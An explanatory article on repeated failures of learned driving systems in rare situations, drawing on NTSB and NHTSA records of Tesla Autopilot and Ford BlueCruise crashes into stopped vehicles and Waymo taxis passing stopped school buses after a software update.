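# Why learned systems fail repeatedly in rare, safety-critical situations

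## What a failure cluster is

A failure cluster is a set of failures by one system in the same recognisable kind of situation, where it fails far more often than elsewhere. The idea matters most for learned systems, whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from hand-written rules. Such a system can perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in one rare, dangerous kind of situation. The best-documented cases involve road vehicles, because US regulators collect crash reports and publish their investigations. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face a similar problem when testing before release.

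An early example is a crash in Culver City, California, on the morning of 22 January 2018. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steering and controlling its speed. A fire engine stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go round it. With no vehicle left to follow, Autopilot accelerated from 21 mph towards the 80 mph the driver had set. A collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, but the automatic emergency brakes did not activate, and the Tesla hit the back of the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was injured. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

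By August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, had found eleven crashes like this one. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists them, with Culver City as the earliest. In each case a Tesla with Autopilot or its cruise control engaged came upon a scene where police, firefighters or other responders were at work, and struck a vehicle there. The crashes injured seventeen people and killed one. They happened in nine states and involved various Tesla models. Most happened after dark, and the scenes were marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

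### Exposure and conditional failure rate

Eleven crashes in the same kind of setting satisfy only half of the definition. The other half, "far more often than elsewhere", requires comparing failure rates, using two more quantities. Exposure is how often a system encounters a given kind of situation, per mile, per conversation or per task. The conditional failure rate is the share of those situations in which the system fails.

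NHTSA's list of crashes doesn't show how often Teslas on Autopilot passed a parked fire engine or police car safely. With an estimated 765,000 cars under investigation, there must have been many safe passes, so the conditional failure rate could be well below 1%. The crashes would still form a cluster as long as Autopilot hit things much less often in ordinary traffic.

Defect investigators use a similar idea. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a public guide to the agency's methods, groups incidents that appear to involve a "common fault condition", meaning the same or a similar part, way of failing and conditions leading to failure. This definition suits mechanical parts such as brakes and steering joints. When thousands of cars run the same software, the "part" is the same in all of them, so incidents have to be grouped mainly by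 the conditions that led to failure.

Scattered random errors have no such conditions in common. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of encounters whatever the situation. Ten encounters with parked fire engines would then produce 0.01 failures on average, and the chance of three or more failures would be about one in eight million. Three failures would be strong evidence of a cluster, but only if someone singled out fire engines before looking at the failures. Anyone who starts from the failures and searches for a shared feature will find one, and a description can be so narrow (a red fire engine, on a Monday, at 8:40) that it fits a single failure and gives a conditional failure rate of 100%. The definition therefore requires a "recognisable" situation, meaning one that other people can pick out in advance and that comes up again.

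Deliberate attacks can also make a system fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, but an attacker creates that situation on purpose, for instance by sticking tape on a road sign to confuse a camera. The attacker also controls how often systems encounter it, which can go from zero to thousands of times overnight. In Culver City, the fire engine was there because of a collision on the other side of the freeway 25 minutes earlier, not to fool a Tesla, and crews will keep parking that way about as often as such collisions happen. Past traffic is therefore a fair guide to future exposure to a cluster, but a poor guide to future attacks. The distinction isn't always clear, because anyone who learns of a cluster can stage the situation deliberately.

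### The overall failure rate

A system's overall failure rate, R, is an average of its conditional failure rates, weighted by how often it meets each kind of situation:

R = sum over situations k of (share of encounters with k) × (failure rate in k)

The shares add up to one. A hypothetical system fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and in 30% of scenes of one rare kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 scenes.

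| Kind of scene | Share of scenes | Failure rate there | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare kind | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| All others | 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.100% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.103% |

Without the rare scenes, R would be 0.100%. The system fails 300 times as often in those scenes as elsewhere, but they raise R by only 0.003 percentage points. Someone who tracked only R could mistake that increase for noise.

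The overall failure rate, R, can improve even while the cluster gets worse. If a software update cuts the failure rate in ordinary situations from 0.1% to 0.09% but doubles the rate in the rare ones from 30% to 60%, R falls from 0.103% to 0.096%. A team that judged the update by R alone would release it.

R also counts every failure equally, regardless of harm. If a failure in the rare scene does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the rare scene accounts for about 3% of the failures and 75% of the harm. NHTSA's investigators account for both severity and frequency by using a risk matrix that rates each hazard green, yellow or red. In the generic version, a hazard that could kill or severely injure someone with little or no warning is red even at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. A hazard that threatens only minor injuries is never rated higher than yellow.

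Measuring slices, which are subsets of the data whose members share a feature, can reveal differences that an average hides. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared human drivers with the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several US cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. By city, the result ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix through 35% lower in San Francisco to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Even a city is a very coarse slice for finding failures that occur in one scene out of 10,000. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a failure cluster, so evidence of overall safety is not evidence that no cluster exists.

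### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

A situation that one driver rarely meets can come up often for a fleet. If a scene comes up once per 100,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year meets it about once every eight years, perhaps half a dozen times in a lifetime of driving. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the weekly mileage of Waymo's system at about two million. A fleet driving that much would meet the scene about 20 times a week, or roughly 1,000 times a year. By June 2026 Waymo was reporting more than four million miles a week, which would mean more than 40 encounters a week.

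If the conditional failure rate is 30%, the smaller of those fleets fails about six times a week. An individual driver with the same weakness would fail about once in 28 years, and might never discover the weakness. The cars in a fleet also share their software. Waymo (2023) describes its updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet", and a flaw in an update reaches the whole fleet in the same way.

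How rare a situation is also depends on how broadly it is defined. In 2023, Waymo's cars met active emergency vehicles about once per 100 miles, or hundreds of times a day, and NHTSA (2026) has told developers of driverless cars that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", engineers' term for unusual situations at the limits of a design. But most of those encounters would be little like the one in Culver City. A police car passing with its siren on is a different problem from a fire engine parked across the lane behind a vehicle that pulls away at the last moment.

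The measured failure rate depends on how broadly the situation is defined. Suppose that parked fire engines account for 1 in 1,000 encounters with emergency vehicles, and that the system fails in 30% of encounters with parked fire engines and 0.1% of the others. Its failure rate for emergency vehicles as a whole is then 0.13%. A tester who measured emergency vehicles as a separate category would see a rate close to the ordinary 0.1% and might well stop there. Defining the situation too narrowly, however, may leave too few encounters to estimate any rate at all.

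### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the standard scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Two of these levels matter for the cases below.

Under NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" while the system continuously helps with steering and with acceleration and braking. Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems, although BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, which covers two fatal BlueCruise crashes into stationary vehicles, describes the driver as still responsible for monitoring the surroundings and detecting hazards.

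At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and the car needs no human driver. Waymo's taxis work this way. The limits are part of the system's operating domain, which means the roads, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for or that regulators allow it to run in. Level 2 systems have operating domains too. Tesla's manual for the Culver City car restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads.

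SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns automation levels to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 for one part of a trip and Level 0 for the next. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment. The levels also describe the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does, so a person who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

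These roles affect how many system failures show up in a crash count. At Level 2, a crash like the one in Culver City happens when the system fails and the driver doesn't correct it. If drivers correct 99 out of 100 such failures, only one leads to a crash, and the rest may leave no public trace. The Culver City driver told investigators that he never saw the fire engine. Autopilot had been on for about 29 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to a design that let him disengage from driving, and to his use of the system against Tesla's warnings. It also judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A Level 4 car has nobody at the wheel to correct its failures, so a larger share of them should become known.

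### How a US defect investigation runs

The NTSB investigates individual accidents and issues recommendations, while NHTSA looks for defects across whole product lines and can order a recall. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from the public. It also collects news stories, lawsuits, and manufacturers' reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims. No set number of complaints triggers a case.

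A formal investigation into a possible new defect normally opens with a preliminary evaluation. Investigators write to the manufacturer for technical documents and records of similar incidents, then assess whether the evidence points to an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for this stage. If investigators need more information, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 18 months. At this stage they can commission tests and ask other manufacturers for comparable data. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2022). When the evidence falls short, the agency closes the case and takes no further action unless new information turns up.

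The two targets add up to 26 months. A fleet that encounters a scene 20 times a week would encounter it more than 2,000 times in that period.

A recall can come at any point, because the manufacturer has the first duty to act. It must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, and must offer owners a free remedy. Most recalls never involve a formal investigation. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls with only 88 formal investigations. When the agency does open one, the manufacturer usually files for a recall before the agency formally finds a defect.

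NHTSA can then open a recall query to investigate whether the repair worked, which it aims to complete in eight months. A query can also cover whether the manufacturer notified owners properly and provided the remedy within a reasonable time. Judging whether the repair worked is the hard part for a failure cluster, because a few months without failures after a software fix may mean only that the cars have not encountered the situation often enough to fail in it again.

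## Why driver-assistance systems hit parked emergency vehicles

A driver-assistance system can lose track of a parked fire engine at several points between its sensors and its brakes. At some of these points the software has learned from example images, but at others it follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, which more training data would not change. Investigators can therefore judge a repair more easily if they know which part of the system failed.

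### From sensor to brake

Most of the cars discussed here have a radar at the front and a camera behind the windscreen. Software searches the data from each for objects, combines the results (a step called fusion) and tracks each object over time. It then picks out the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane.

Three functions use the result. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, or holds the driver's chosen speed if there is none. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a hazard. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Each function has its own conditions for acting, so a car can detect a parked vehicle, sound a warning and still not brake.

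| Step | Learned or hand-written | How the system can lose a parked vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Radar measurement | Neither: physics and signal processing | The echo resembles echoes from signs and bridges |
| Camera detection | Learned from labelled images | An odd shape, darkness or glare lowers the detector's confidence |
| Fusion | Largely hand-written | Radar and camera disagree |
| Cruise control | Hand-written | A rule excludes stationary vehicles, or the car speeds up because it has detected no lead vehicle |
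| Emergency braking | Hand-written | Confidence falls short of a fixed threshold |

The middle column describes common practice. The NTSB crash reports do not explain how Tesla or Ford trained its camera software. It is also hard to separate what the system learned from what engineers chose, because a learned detector gives each object a confidence score and engineers set the threshold at which the car acts. A low score and a strict threshold can together cause a miss.

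### Radar and stationary objects

A car's radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. It measures speed through the Doppler effect: when the gap between the car and an object is closing, the echo returns at a higher frequency than the radar sent out. The size of the shift is

frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × transmitted frequency ÷ speed of light

Many car radars transmit at about 77 GHz. On a car travelling at 72 mph, the radar receives an echo from a stationary object straight ahead with its frequency shifted by about 16,500 Hz. The echo from a vehicle ahead doing 65 mph in the same direction shifts by only about 1,600 Hz, because the gap is closing at 7 mph. Moving traffic therefore stands out from the stationary background.

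Radar has difficulty distinguishing a parked fire engine from the signs, barriers and bridges around it, because their echoes have much the same frequency shift. The radar also measures direction, but that may not be enough to tell them apart. A sign 20 feet above the road and 500 feet ahead is only about two degrees higher than a vehicle in the lane below, and a radar with poor vertical resolution cannot separate them. In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB lists false detections from overpasses and bridge abutments among radar's main limitations. Manufacturers may therefore design their systems to delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary vehicle.

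Ford applied a stricter rule to adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes. Above 65 mph, the system does not slow down for stationary vehicles, even ones its sensors have detected. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, for example because it stopped before it came into range. The system should still respond to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Mach-E.

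Ford told NTSB that it made this choice because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and sudden, needless braking affects the traffic around the car. It added that these errors become more likely at long range, where a fast car must detect obstacles. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph, drivers may take their hands off the wheel even though cruise control will not slow for a stopped car.

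The rarity of stopped vehicles encourages engineers to make the system ignore stationary objects. Suppose a radar detects ten signs, bridges and posts per mile, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a stopped vehicle. The car would brake for nothing once every 1,000 miles. If it meets a real stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles, it would brake falsely 100 times for each time it needed to brake. Ignoring stationary objects prevents the false braking and is defensible on average performance, but the system then fails almost every time a stopped vehicle does appear.

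Even late braking would make a large difference at these speeds. In a worked example, NTSB assumes a car starts braking hard 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, which is enough distance to stop from 62 mph. A car traveling at 74 mph would cover that distance in about 1.3 seconds without braking. With braking, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. NTSB cites a study of US crash data that estimates the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

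Ford's rule is documented, but there is weaker evidence that a similar filter caused the Tesla crashes. Tesla's manual for the Culver City car warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. A radar filter could explain that limitation, but so could a slow camera or a cautious threshold. The Tesla was also travelling far below 50 mph when it hit the fire engine. Some newer cars have no radar, so discarded radar echoes cannot explain their crashes.

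### Unusual shapes and flashing lights

Emergency braking on the Culver City car required the radar and the camera to agree. Tesla told the NTSB that the system could be late to classify a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a threat, or could fail to do so. A fire engine parked diagonally presents a corner instead of the flat rear of a car in traffic. That shape could have been a problem, but investigators could not check because they had no camera data from the crash.

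Flashing lights are another possible cause. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect on camera software. The researchers fitted red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds each with the lights off and on. They then ran every frame through four widely used object detectors, all trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs.

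With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three of the detectors (YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN) fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, SSD's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The researchers found similar swings in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

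The timing of the swings suggests that the lights caused them. The researchers measured a set of blue lights with an optical sensor and found a peak at about 1.3 hertz, the same frequency at which the detectors' scores rose and fell. Glare from the lights changed the colours of the car in the image. The scores also varied with the type of light. With one red and blue set, Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames, while with a blue set it scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames.

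Darkness made the effect worse. Feldman and colleagues filmed a Ford Fiesta from five metres away, ten times at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. Scores stayed high in the dark when the emergency lights were off.

A dip in confidence doesn't necessarily cause a crash. At 1.3 hertz, a dip comes about every three-quarters of a second, and the score can recover before the next one. The dips would have little effect on a system that acts on one confident frame, but could have a much larger effect on one that needs steady detection across many frames. Many driver-assistance systems use tracking software to follow objects between frames, but none of the three trackers the researchers tried made up for the lost detections.

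The experiments also give some evidence that the weakness comes from training. Driving datasets contain few images of emergency lights at night, so the researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time photographs and retrained three detectors on them. On real YouTube footage of emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN's average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while YOLOv3's rose only from 0.50 to 0.54 and SSD's fell from 0.49 to 0.40. Adding a filter that removed the glare before detection raised YOLOv3 to 0.71 and SSD to 0.56. Missing training examples seem to be a large part of the problem for Faster R-CNN, but not for all three detectors.

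Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector and warn that their findings may not match the causes of the real crashes. They also studied the camera without the radar. Most of the Autopilot crashes on NHTSA's list happened after dark, which fits their explanation. However, almost any emergency scene at night has flashing lights, so the list is not enough to separate the effect of the lights from that of a vehicle standing still in the road. The explanation fits the Culver City crash poorly, because that crash happened in the morning and the laboratory effect was weak in daylight.

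When the researchers reported their results, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights in some circumstances. It did not name a system or a crash. Laboratory evidence shows that flashing lights can disrupt a common kind of camera software, but no published crash investigation has yet identified them as the cause.

### People in reflective clothing

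Emergency scenes also put people on the road, often in reflective clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested how such clothing affects automatic braking. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin moving across a crosswalk at night.

Kidd and Spivey dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. They also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level US highway authorities recommend at crosswalks. They repeated each combination up to three times, for 167 trials in all.

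The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of trials overall. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in only 2%. When the mannequin wore the reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all, whatever the street lighting. Both did better in at least some conditions when it wore plain black clothing. With 20 lux of street lighting, for example, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% on average. When the mannequin wore the reflective jacket, the Honda again did not slow, while the Mazda cut its speed by 53% to 62%, depending on the lighting.

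Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, so that the software no longer recognised a person, but they could not check this without access to the software. They also suspect that developers may tune their systems too closely to standard test mannequins, which have a fixed appearance. The Subaru's results show that a car can brake for a person in reflective strips, so the problem lies in how particular systems work.

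The strips in these tests were on black clothing, whereas road workers and emergency crews usually wear them on bright fluorescent material. The US motoring organisation AAA tested high-visibility clothing of the kind roadside assistance crews wear. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, its effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The systems had improved overall, avoiding none of the night-time impacts in AAA's tests in 2019 and 60% in 2025. All of these are track tests involving people on foot, so they do little to explain why a car would hit a fire engine. They do suggest that a responder standing beside one may be at risk because the system may not detect someone in high-visibility clothing.

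### When the car ahead changes lane

Even a good detector cannot find a vehicle that is hidden from its sensors. In a "cut-out", the car ahead changes lane and exposes a stopped vehicle. The driver-assistance system then has only a few seconds to detect the stopped vehicle, decide that it is in the way and brake.

The Culver City crash was a cut-out. The data that NTSB obtained from the Tesla give this sequence:

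| Time before impact | Event | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 seconds | The Tesla follows one vehicle at a distance of 30 to 46 feet | Rises from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 seconds | It follows a second vehicle, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet | 21 mph |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The second vehicle moves to the right | About 21 mph |
| Last 3 seconds | With no lead vehicle, cruise control accelerates towards the set speed of 80 mph | Rises from 21 mph |
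| 0.49 seconds | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver | Still rising |
| Impact | No automatic or driver braking | 30.9 mph |

Three seconds before the crash, the fire engine was a little over 100 feet away, judging by the Tesla's speed. The Tesla was doing 21 mph and could have stopped in under 20 feet once its brakes were fully on. By the time the system detected the fire engine, the car was doing about 30 mph and needed more than 30 feet to stop, but only about 20 feet remained.

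The system took about three seconds to detect the fire engine after it came into view, and the available data do not show why. Meanwhile the car accelerated, because cruise control returns to the set speed when it detects no lead vehicle, whether the road is clear or the system has missed an obstacle.

That rule made the crash worse regardless of how good the detector was. If the car had held its speed after the lead vehicle moved away, it would have hit the fire engine at 21 mph, with less than half the energy of the actual crash, and the driver would have had slightly more time to react. But holding speed after every such lane change would usually be unnecessary, because the road ahead is nearly always clear, and drivers expect cruise control to speed up when it is.

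Other manufacturers' systems have trouble with the same situation. In 2018, the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of ten models. It called cut-outs challenging because the car must quickly detect a stationary vehicle that suddenly comes into view. The NTSB adds that several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, which is difficult even when nothing blocks the view.

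### Ford BlueCruise at night

The two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened at night and involved ordinary cars stopped in a traffic lane. Neither crash involved a fire engine or emergency beacons, so a driver-assistance system can fail to respond to a stationary vehicle even when both are absent.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. Another motorist had swerved around the Honda, but she estimated that she did so 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. NTSB therefore ruled out a cut-out, in which a vehicle changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped one ahead. The view along the road was clear for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Street lamps lit the lanes, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on.

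Neither the Ford's driver nor its driver-assistance system braked. The module that should have stored the sensor readings recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence.

A second crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, left a more useful record. At 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E stored readings five times a second for the last two seconds before impact.

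At the start of that record, the system was tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right. The NTSB concluded that this was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the log contains no vehicle. But a picture taken by the Ford's own camera one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead.

The stopped Elantra first appears in the log at 0.4 seconds, when it was 49 feet away. The system gave it a confidence of 0, but emergency braking required 5. The camera software had registered no threat, so investigators thought the radar had probably produced the detection. The system requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second. Because the log covers just two seconds, the NTSB could not determine whether the other car's lane change had hidden the Elantra until too late.

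The Philadelphia log shows a detection failure, but better detection would have solved only part of the problem. If the system had recognised the Elantra earlier, emergency braking might have reduced the force of the crash. Even with perfect detection, cruise control would not have slowed the car, because the car was travelling above the 65 mph limit in Ford's rule. The same was true in San Antonio, where the legal speed limit was 70 mph.

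Ford already knew about the limitation. Its representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at highway speed in the dark. The Mach-E had done well in standard braking tests, but the tests with a stationary car ahead went no faster than about 50 mph.

The system therefore depended on the driver, and the car's driver monitoring was also weak. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where drivers are looking and warns them after they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. Looking back for 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The San Antonio driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. He received no warning in those five seconds. In Philadelphia, the monitoring system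 rated the driver as attentive with high confidence, but its image of her from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight.

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, due to distraction in San Antonio and to alcohol and probable phone use in Philadelphia. It also found that both drivers relied too heavily on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, it named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it also blamed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to build effective speed control into BlueCruise.

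The board asked Ford to stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running, and to limit speeding. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. It also asked NHTSA to make manufacturers record what their driver-assistance systems do before a crash, which would help investigators avoid another data gap like the one in San Antonio.

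NHTSA has been running a separate defect investigation, which it upgraded in early 2025 after finding that BlueCruise had limitations in the "detection of stationary vehicles in certain conditions". It sent Ford questions in June 2025, and Ford answered in August.

New cars will also have to meet a federal braking standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024, most of them by September 2029. According to NTSB, emergency braking will have to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, it will only have to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed. Both BlueCruise crashes happened in that higher range. The standard covers collision warnings and emergency braking but not cruise control, so it would not by itself force Ford to drop its 65 mph rule.

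## How a software update made robotaxis pass stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly detected a stopped school bus, slowed or stopped for it, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The Fords and Teslas described above, by contrast, hit vehicles that their software had detected late or not at all. Waymo traced the behaviour to a single software release and reported this to NHTSA, so the cause is much clearer than in the Culver City or San Antonio crashes.

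When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end, in both directions if the road is undivided.

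On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed the crossing control arm close to students who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October.

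### A priority rule and a new prediction method

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that notified NHTSA of the recall, attributes the behaviour to two parts of the software. One is a feature that keeps the taxi out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. If the software determines that the taxi is blocking one, the taxi moves. The other predicts what nearby road users are about to do.

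The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, but the release of 20 August 2025 changed the prediction method. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The taxi then drove on to get out of the way.

Waymo has not published the calculation, but a made-up example shows how better prediction could have this effect. Suppose the software estimates the probability that a bus is trying to pull away, and the taxi moves whenever that estimate is above 50%.

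| Situation | Old estimate | New estimate | What the taxi should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus about to leave its stop | 70% | 90% | Move |
| City bus still letting people on | 30% | 10% | Wait |
| School bus with its stop arm out | 20% | 60% | Wait |

The new method is more accurate for city buses and less accurate for school buses. If school buses with their arms out make up 1% of these encounters and the rest are split equally between the other two rows, the average error falls from about 30 percentage points to about 11. But the estimate for the school bus has crossed 50%, so the taxi now drives past it every time.

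Each part could look sound on its own. A taxi that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board, so a feature that moves the taxi makes sense. More accurate predictions are a good reason for a new release. A test of the feature with the old predictions would have found nothing wrong, and a test of the new predictions without the feature might have found nothing either. The fault appeared only when the feature and the new predictions ran together near a school bus that was loading or unloading.

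Software that predicts traffic usually learns from recorded driving, while engineers often set priorities by hand. Waymo did not specify in its recall report how it built either part. The report does show that the taxi could prioritize moving out of a school bus's way over waiting for the bus's stop arm. This flaw existed before the update, but the old predictions had not exposed it.

Waymo reports that its updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This fix is more robust than correcting the predictions alone, because a later release could get the predictions wrong again. But it addresses only one pair of competing priorities. In June, Waymo (2026) decided on a recall over closed construction zones, and one suspected cause was again a misplaced priority, this time on avoiding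 other freeway hazards.

### From release to recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event; the Atlanta incident happens the same day |
| 25 September | First of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation |
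| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 linked citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo found the first known event through field monitoring, its own review of how the cars behave in service. A taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Nobody issued a citation. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident, because Waymo gives no location and NHTSA says the Atlanta taxi stopped first.

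Neither event revealed the cause by itself. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October, while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. The company sent out the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the repair of the fleet. The taxis drove roughly two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in that time, although fewer and fewer taxis were running the faulty version after 5 November.

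The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and because they shared the faulty software, Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

Waymo had already finished the repair when it filed the recall. It owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify and no workshop visits to arrange. A week after the hotfix was complete, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a suitable fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one. The company said it believed that the November updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

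### What NHTSA inferred from one media report

When NHTSA opened its evaluation, it had a record of one incident and no crashes, injuries or deaths. A crash-reporting system would not have revealed the problem, because a taxi can pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone. The agency still judged the likelihood of earlier incidents to be "high", based on its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, which had passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

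The taxis drove two million miles a week, so the illegal pass reported in Atlanta was probably not the only one. Suppose they meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, or 200 times a week. If the media report only one illegal pass in 20, a single report suggests about 20 passes. If Atlanta had been the only one, it would have had just a 1 in 20 chance of being reported.

The argument has a weakness that NHTSA may not have been able to see in October. Miles driven on older software provide no evidence about a fault introduced by a new release. The taxis drove only about nine million miles between the wide deployment in mid-September and the opening of the evaluation, and most of the 100 million came earlier. The agency's conclusion was still right. The citations that Waymo linked to the behaviour began on 25 September, three weeks before the evaluation opened. Waymo's engineers had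 also started from an increase in the rate of passing buses, which suggests that some taxis had passed buses before the release, for other reasons.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, investigators tried to measure exposure directly by asking how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. They also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to at least 30 seconds after it, alongside renderings of the taxi's planned path and its predictions for other road users. The renderings could show an error like the one Waymo had found, whereas ordinary video would show only the taxi waiting and then leaving.

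### Cameras on the Austin buses

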